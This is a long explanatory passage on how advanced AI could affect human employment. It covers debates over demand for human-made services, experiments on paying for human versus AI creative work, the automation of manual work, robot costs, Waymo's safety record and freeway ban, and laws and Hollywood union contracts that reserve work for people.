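| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Machine-made goods that one unit of labor buys | Labor's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity of those goods more than halves their price relative to labor, so total spending on them falls relative to spending on labor. Someone who already has a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse full of the same things.

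Trammell does not expect this to happen. One of his reasons is that human services take up time, which stays scarce however rich people become. He changes the model so that each hour with a human performer is an hour away from machine-made entertainment of quality N:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is the fraction of a person's time spent on the human-intrinsic good. Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, the person does best to spend no time on it (L = 0), even if the performer works for free. Trammell thinks that many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and that the rich people among them wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free.

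Human work would also have to compete with everything else in limited supply, including natural beaches, historical artifacts and minerals. Mining alone is 1.2% of US output, while arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6%. The very rich can also compete for status without hiring anyone, by trying to own more capital than their rivals.

His main objection is that the model holds the list of products fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers' share of spending is still close to zero today because people invented new products, such as cars and smartphones. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Coca-Cola. The company controls the supply of its original drink, and Americans buy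 far more soda than they did in 1940, but the drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% to under 20% since then as rivals introduced new drinks.

Joachim Hubmer's research on the US economy, which both Imas and Trammell cite, finds that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, so growth by itself should raise labor's share of income. That share fell anyway because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. Imas takes this as confirmation that demand for labor-intensive goods grows with income, while Trammell takes it as evidence that the effect of technology has been larger.

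The two argued about this in the comments under Imas's essay. Trammell wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages, and that society has become hundreds of times richer without spending much on human performers. Imas replied that performers are too narrow a test, because his category also includes nurses, teachers and baristas. He also argued that medieval lords had no mass-produced alternative to artisans' work, whereas today's rich have one and still favor human services. Trammell answered that today's rich may favor them only because nobody has yet invented what they would like better, so a future middle-class family could be richer than a billionaire is now and still spend less on human services.

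Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot. But nurses and teachers have also been protected because machines couldn't do their jobs, so counting them can't settle the argument. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between human and machine versions of the same thing.

### What people say and what they pay

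People consistently rate creative work lower when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such studies. People liked the same paintings less, and rated them lower in beauty, profundity and worth, when the paintings were labeled as AI-made. Labels had similar effects on opinions of music and the credibility of news headlines. However, people give up nothing by giving a low rating.

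In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it, while the other half believed that Brown had. The ChatGPT group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest gaps for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it.

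The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1%, in money and by a few seconds in work time. More than a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they offered no more when they thought a human had written the story. Participants made their offers halfway through the story, when they may have wanted to know how it ended, so the test is weaker evidence of whether they would have started an AI-written story.

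In a larger experiment, the AI also did the creative work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had amateurs and people in creative jobs, such as game development and graphic design, design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI wrote instructions for the same agent, but it had only one attempt and could not test the game. Buyers then stated how much of their own earnings they would pay to play a finished game instead of the plain version it started from. The three studies had 1,025 participants in total.

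In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no measurable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who the designer was and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help either. Buyers who had to guess could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones.

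This result suggests that a "made by humans" label will do little to sell ordinary products, but it is weaker evidence about nurses or concerts. The human designers had used AI too, so no buyer was offered a game made without it. More importantly, a one-minute game by an anonymous stranger doesn't offer a relationship, exclusivity, a story about its maker or anyone who has to answer for it. The experiment shows that human authorship is worth little when it brings none of these. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to star musicians and authors, and they think buyers might pay more if they knew the maker.

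People seem willing to pay more for something exclusive. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for physical art prints. When a print was the only copy instead of one of many, people bid 44% more for human-made art and 21% more for art made with AI. Imas attributes the difference to a feeling that anything an AI helped make is reproducible, however few copies exist. The percentages come from bids, but they measure only what exclusivity adds, not the whole premium for human work.

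If buyers can't tell human-made goods from AI-made ones, sellers also need a way to prove that a person made them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) suggests that the cost of proof could help sellers, since a higher price would make certified human work more of a status symbol. The paper presents this as a prediction and notes that nobody has systematically documented demand for human-made goods that rises with their price. In-person work such as bedside nursing doesn't need certification, at least until robots can pass for people.

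None of these experiments tested care work, which employs a large part of Imas's 50 million people. They provide some evidence that people value tailoring more when a person does it, but little evidence that they feel the same way about ordinary fiction or games.

### How many jobs, and at what pay

Tyler Cowen, one of the more confident forecasters, told a conference in New York that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He expects physical presence, charisma and looks to matter more, and thinks lawyers, consultants and finance partners may lose out to people who take initiative with AI. "The egghead class, I think, will take a tumble in status," he said, and he believes losing status hurts more than losing income.

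Cowen's forecast is not about AGI in the sense used here. He expects AI to raise US growth from 2% to only 2.5% a year, because government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which make up 40–50% of the economy, will adapt slowly. His advice also depends mostly on what machines can't do yet. He recommends "messy" jobs whose duties keep changing, along with testing drugs, running experiments, gathering data and maintaining power grids. He would not be surprised if health care grew from just under 20% of the US economy to over 30% within several decades. Only his remarks on entertainers, athletes and comedians rely on people preferring humans as such. He expects more of these jobs because people will have more money and leisure, and because fans still prefer to watch human chess players.

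The earnings of stars like these could keep labor's share of income from vanishing without helping other workers much. Trammell points out that typical wages could shrink to almost nothing as a share of output while a few top entertainers earned enormous sums.

For ordinary workers, care is the more important case. Families already want a person to look after a small child or a frail parent, and childcare workers and home aides face no competition from machines, yet they earn little. A strong preference for humans is not enough for good wages, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work and how much those who need it can spend.

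If AI takes over diagnosis and planning in care work and leaves people to provide company and comfort, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that more people will qualify for the jobs and pay will fall, as it did for inventory clerks. Office workers who lose their jobs would add to the competition for them.

Much richer customers would have the opposite effect. In Trammell's first model, the wage for a unit of labor rises from a tenth of a unit of machine-made goods to 810 units, although everyone is already working. But the typical person in the model has enough income to be a customer. If one person in a hundred owned all the machines and everyone else's only income came from work, keeping everyone employed would require each owner to buy the full-time work of 99 people, with only 24 hours a day in which to be looked after.

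Imas himself has warned that an economy could shrink if displaced workers had no money and owners had all they wanted. He thinks the endless appetite for status and exclusivity makes this less likely, since owners would keep finding human services to spend on. That spending might sustain employment, but it would be unlikely to support high wages because there would be few buyers and many sellers.

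Ozimek relies on government instead. He expects AI to produce enough growth to pay for redistribution, which would let many more people afford restaurants, personal trainers and handmade goods. If the resulting jobs still paid badly, he would add a wage subsidy, developed with his colleague Ben Glasner, to raise low pay and encourage employers to hire. EIG acknowledges that a subsidy can only increase existing demand for human work and that redistribution is a political challenge. Government support would matter more to home aides than any further rise in the public's preference for human company, because many of the people they look after can't afford to pay them more.

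## Physical work and work reserved for people by law or contract

Home aides still have jobs partly because clients prefer a person and partly because no robot can yet bathe and dress a frail person reliably. Few customers mind whether a person or a machine fixes a leak, so plumbers and roofers still have jobs almost entirely because robots cannot yet do the work reliably.

### Why movement is harder to automate than reasoning

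In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match an adult at checkers far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and tasks people find easy are often hard for machines.

The usual explanation is that animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. Catching a ball feels easy because the brain does the difficult part without conscious effort. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have done the same, so people are fairly bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to do better.

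*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses this idea to rank US occupations by exposure. Following a theory by the researcher Ege Erdil, the index combines four properties of a task: how much training data exists, how much the task relies on tacit knowledge, whether the brain has a built-in advantage, as it does in processing touch, and how much people differ at the task. People differ widely at mathematics but little at walking, which suggests that evolution has already brought nearly everyone close to the limit at walking.

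Three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored each property from 0 to 2 for about 19,000 tasks in a US Department of Labor database. Schaal averaged the scores for each occupation, counting its core tasks twice. The five least exposed occupations were riggers (who move heavy loads with cables and cranes), power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings, and oil and gas laborers. Construction, agriculture and maintenance were the least exposed broad categories, while management, science and engineering were the most exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

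The ranking agrees fairly well with the one by Eloundou and colleagues (a correlation of 0.72), but language models did much of the rating for both, so the two rankings may share mistakes. Google's model completed only about 60% of its ratings and tended to rate any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether tacit knowledge rises or falls with pay, so it can't show whether such knowledge protects senior staff.

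Schaal's index is more useful for guessing which jobs will be automated last than for identifying jobs that will never be automated. Two of its four properties can change, because companies can collect more data and researchers can find better algorithms. Schaal therefore goes too far in presenting the index as a measure of how automatable a task is in principle, whatever today's AI can do.

### What robots can do at the end of 2026

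A test by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, suggests that missing data explains much of the difficulty. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not been in before. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior. These are the company's own results, and a robot that leaves 44% of its tasks unfinished is still too unreliable to be of much use in a home. But the improvement came from data, which companies can buy more of.

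Humanoid robots are still rare in paid work. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where the robot may be part of the attraction. By comparison, the United States alone had 1.48 million stock and inventory clerks in 2018.

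Humanoid robots in factories mostly move parts. BMW is testing one of Figure's robots in South Carolina, where it takes components out of containers and loads them onto trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), which cites a New York Times story. Ben Armstrong of MIT doubts that humanoids are worth the expense, since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

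In one of the larger plans, the logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoid robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Independent figures on the cost and reliability of humanoid robots are scarce. In the trade news article *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, Blake (2026) puts the cost of making an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. A battery charge lasts two to four hours, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. The robots also still can't reliably open different kinds of packaging.

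A $100,000 robot that lasts three years and works 2,000 hours a year costs about $17 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it is half as fast as a person, replacing an hour of human work costs about $33, which is more than many warehouses pay. A $30,000 robot that matched human speed would cost $5 an hour.

Driving is the physical job that machines have come closest to taking over. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. If a full-time driver gives about 70 rides a week, those rides equal the work of roughly 7,000 drivers.

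Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

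Even so, on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The department acted because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and a pause that lasted until late July. Waymo has again paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and now tests on freeways only with specialists behind the wheel.

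A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers on average and still fail in situations that rarely look the same twice, such as construction zones. Similar variety makes repair and building work hard to automate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo's remote staff still help cars that get into difficulty. These jobs are new, but there must be far fewer of them than cars, or Waymo would save little by removing the driver.

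### A lasting niche or a delay

A lack of skilled machines could protect manual workers for a long time after AI can do most office work, though under AGI it wouldn't protect them forever. Once one robot has the software to rewire a house, every robot with the same hardware can have that skill within days. The hardware takes longer to spread, because someone has to build each robot, and it has to cost less than the person it replaces.

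Robots will probably take over warehouse work first, because warehouses are large and similar to one another. Repairs in old buildings, where every job is different, should be automated much later. Manual jobs therefore look likely to disappear at different times rather than last indefinitely, and AI that speeds up robotics research would make all of them disappear sooner.

Wages for manual work could fall well before robots can do it. Suppose there are 60 office workers and 20 manual workers, and 10 of the office workers lose their jobs and move into manual work. There are now 30 manual workers, so if customers spend the same total amount on manual work as before, average pay falls by a third. Spending would have to rise by half to prevent this. That could happen if AI made other things cheaper or if data centers needed many more electricians, but office workers who lost their salaries would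 spend less on manual work such as kitchen renovations.

Licenses and apprenticeships would slow entry into the skilled trades, and a 55-year-old accountant is unlikely to become a roofer. Newcomers to physical work would go first to cleaning, delivery and basic laboring, where pay is already low. AI could also make the skilled trades easier to enter. If a beginner can point a phone camera at the pipes and have a program identify which valve to close, the job requires less expertise. Autor and Thompson's theory then predicts more entrants and lower pay. The cost of a robot also caps wages, and that cap would fall from $33 an hour toward $5 as robots get cheaper and faster.

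### Three ways to reserve work by law

A law can keep people in a job that machines do well. How many people it keeps depends on what it requires of them.

Some laws require a person to do the work. In August 2025, Illinois banned therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. This kind of rule protects the most jobs because every session needs a therapist. But it doesn't guarantee that people will book sessions. The law exempts self-help materials, and people in distress can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

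Other laws let a machine do the work but require a person to approve or oversee it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and override or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since January 2025, California has let only a doctor or another qualified health professional deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. The rule covers only denials, so an insurer's software can still approve claims without human review.

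Oversight rules may preserve very few jobs. If one licensed person can sign off on the work that 50 people used to do, the rule keeps one job in 50. Demand would have to grow 50-fold to bring back the rest. Even if the license became valuable enough to double the remaining person's pay, the group's total pay would fall by 96%.

The ratio can be much higher than 50 to 1 if nobody checks how carefully people review. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used software to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could reject 24,000 requests in an eight-hour day.

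A third kind of law gives people the right to demand human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions made entirely by machine if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The number of jobs this creates depends on how many people ask, because staff have to review only those decisions.

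Governments can also loosen these rules. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as opioids. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could act alone. Other oversight rules could also end after a successful trial period, because each decision a person checks adds to the evidence on whether checking is still necessary.

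### What the writers' and actors' unions won

Contracts can also reserve work for people. The best-known examples come from Hollywood, where the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Both signed new four-year contracts in 2026.

The Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 contract makes AI-written scripts less useful for cutting writers' pay, though it doesn't ban them. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that AI can't count as a writer, so a person hired to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, and the studio can't pay them only the lower rewrite fee. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent.

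The 2026 contract keeps these terms but adds little on training AI with writers' scripts. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses scripts for training must notify the guild, which can then request a discussion, including about payment. The company doesn't have to get the writers' consent or pay them.

A staffing rule that requires some series to employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner, may do more for employment than any of the AI clauses. From 2027, the rule will extend to more pay-TV and streaming series. According to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, this extension applies only to programs filmed in the United States or Canada, so a studio can avoid it by filming elsewhere.

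One kind of imitation actors face is the digital replica, which reproduces a particular performer. Since 2023, studios have needed the performer's consent to make and use a replica, with some exceptions for uses such as satire. Performers are also entitled to payment. When a replica does work that a studio had hired the actor to do, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked.

A synthetic performer, such as the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood, isn't a copy of any one person, so there is no individual to ask for permission or pay. In 2023 the actors' union won only the right to be notified and to bargain when a studio wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a person. Many expected the union to demand in 2026 that studios pay what a human would have earned for the role into a fund, an idea known as the "Tilly Tax". Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was unacceptable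 to them (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

The union settled for a test that studios must meet before using a synthetic performer. Studios agreed to keep using union performers "overwhelmingly" and to put a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play only if it brings "significant additional value". They have to show that value over both a human actor and a digital replica of one, and bargain with the union first. If the two sides don't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages higher than the actor's pay. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator might have to decide whether, for example, a lower cost counts. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will deter studios. He expects a dispute to take about a month, which is a long delay for a production with a shooting schedule.

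That deterrent may work while synthetic performers are a novelty. It will weaken if they become much cheaper than actors or if arbitrators start ruling for the studios. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that over 90% of voters approved the contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted.

Neither contract binds companies that haven't signed it. SAG-AFTRA can forbid its members to work for them, but that doesn't stop a producer who doesn't want to use actors. A London production company created Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

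### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The best argument for reserving work for people is accountability, but the Cigna case suggests that requiring a signature provides little of it. Limiting how many cases each reviewer may sign would provide more accountability and preserve more jobs, but it would cost whoever pays the premiums more.

Dignity is a separate reason to reserve some work for people. Some people would find it degrading for a machine to sentence or fire them, even if it made fewer mistakes than a person. This is a stronger reason to require human judges than human screenwriters, because an AI-written script doesn't pass judgment on anyone.

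Protection also gives older workers time to reach retirement, which may be only a few years away for a 60-year-old, and younger workers time to retrain. The Hollywood contracts both run until mid-2030, which is long enough for either. However, neither contract can make studios keep producing. The number of writing jobs has fallen despite the 2023 protections, and the WGA blames a contraction of the industry.

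Reserving work for people mainly hurts customers and people trying to enter the occupation. Doctronic charged $4 for a prescription renewal when Utah's pilot began, far less than most doctors charge for an appointment. A ban on AI therapy most harms people who can't afford a therapist, if the AI would have helped them. People who already hold a license or a union job gain the most. Among writers, the benefits go to those who keep finding work. From July 2027, a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the guild's health plan, up from $46,759.

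Competition from places without such rules limits how well laws and contracts can reserve work for people. Human judges face little of this competition, because a defendant in Illinois can't choose a cheaper court abroad. Screenwriters and actors are more exposed, because audiences can watch films made anywhere. If viewers accept synthetic performers, studios that have to hire people will lose business to producers that don't, and the union will have to choose between weaker terms and fewer jobs.
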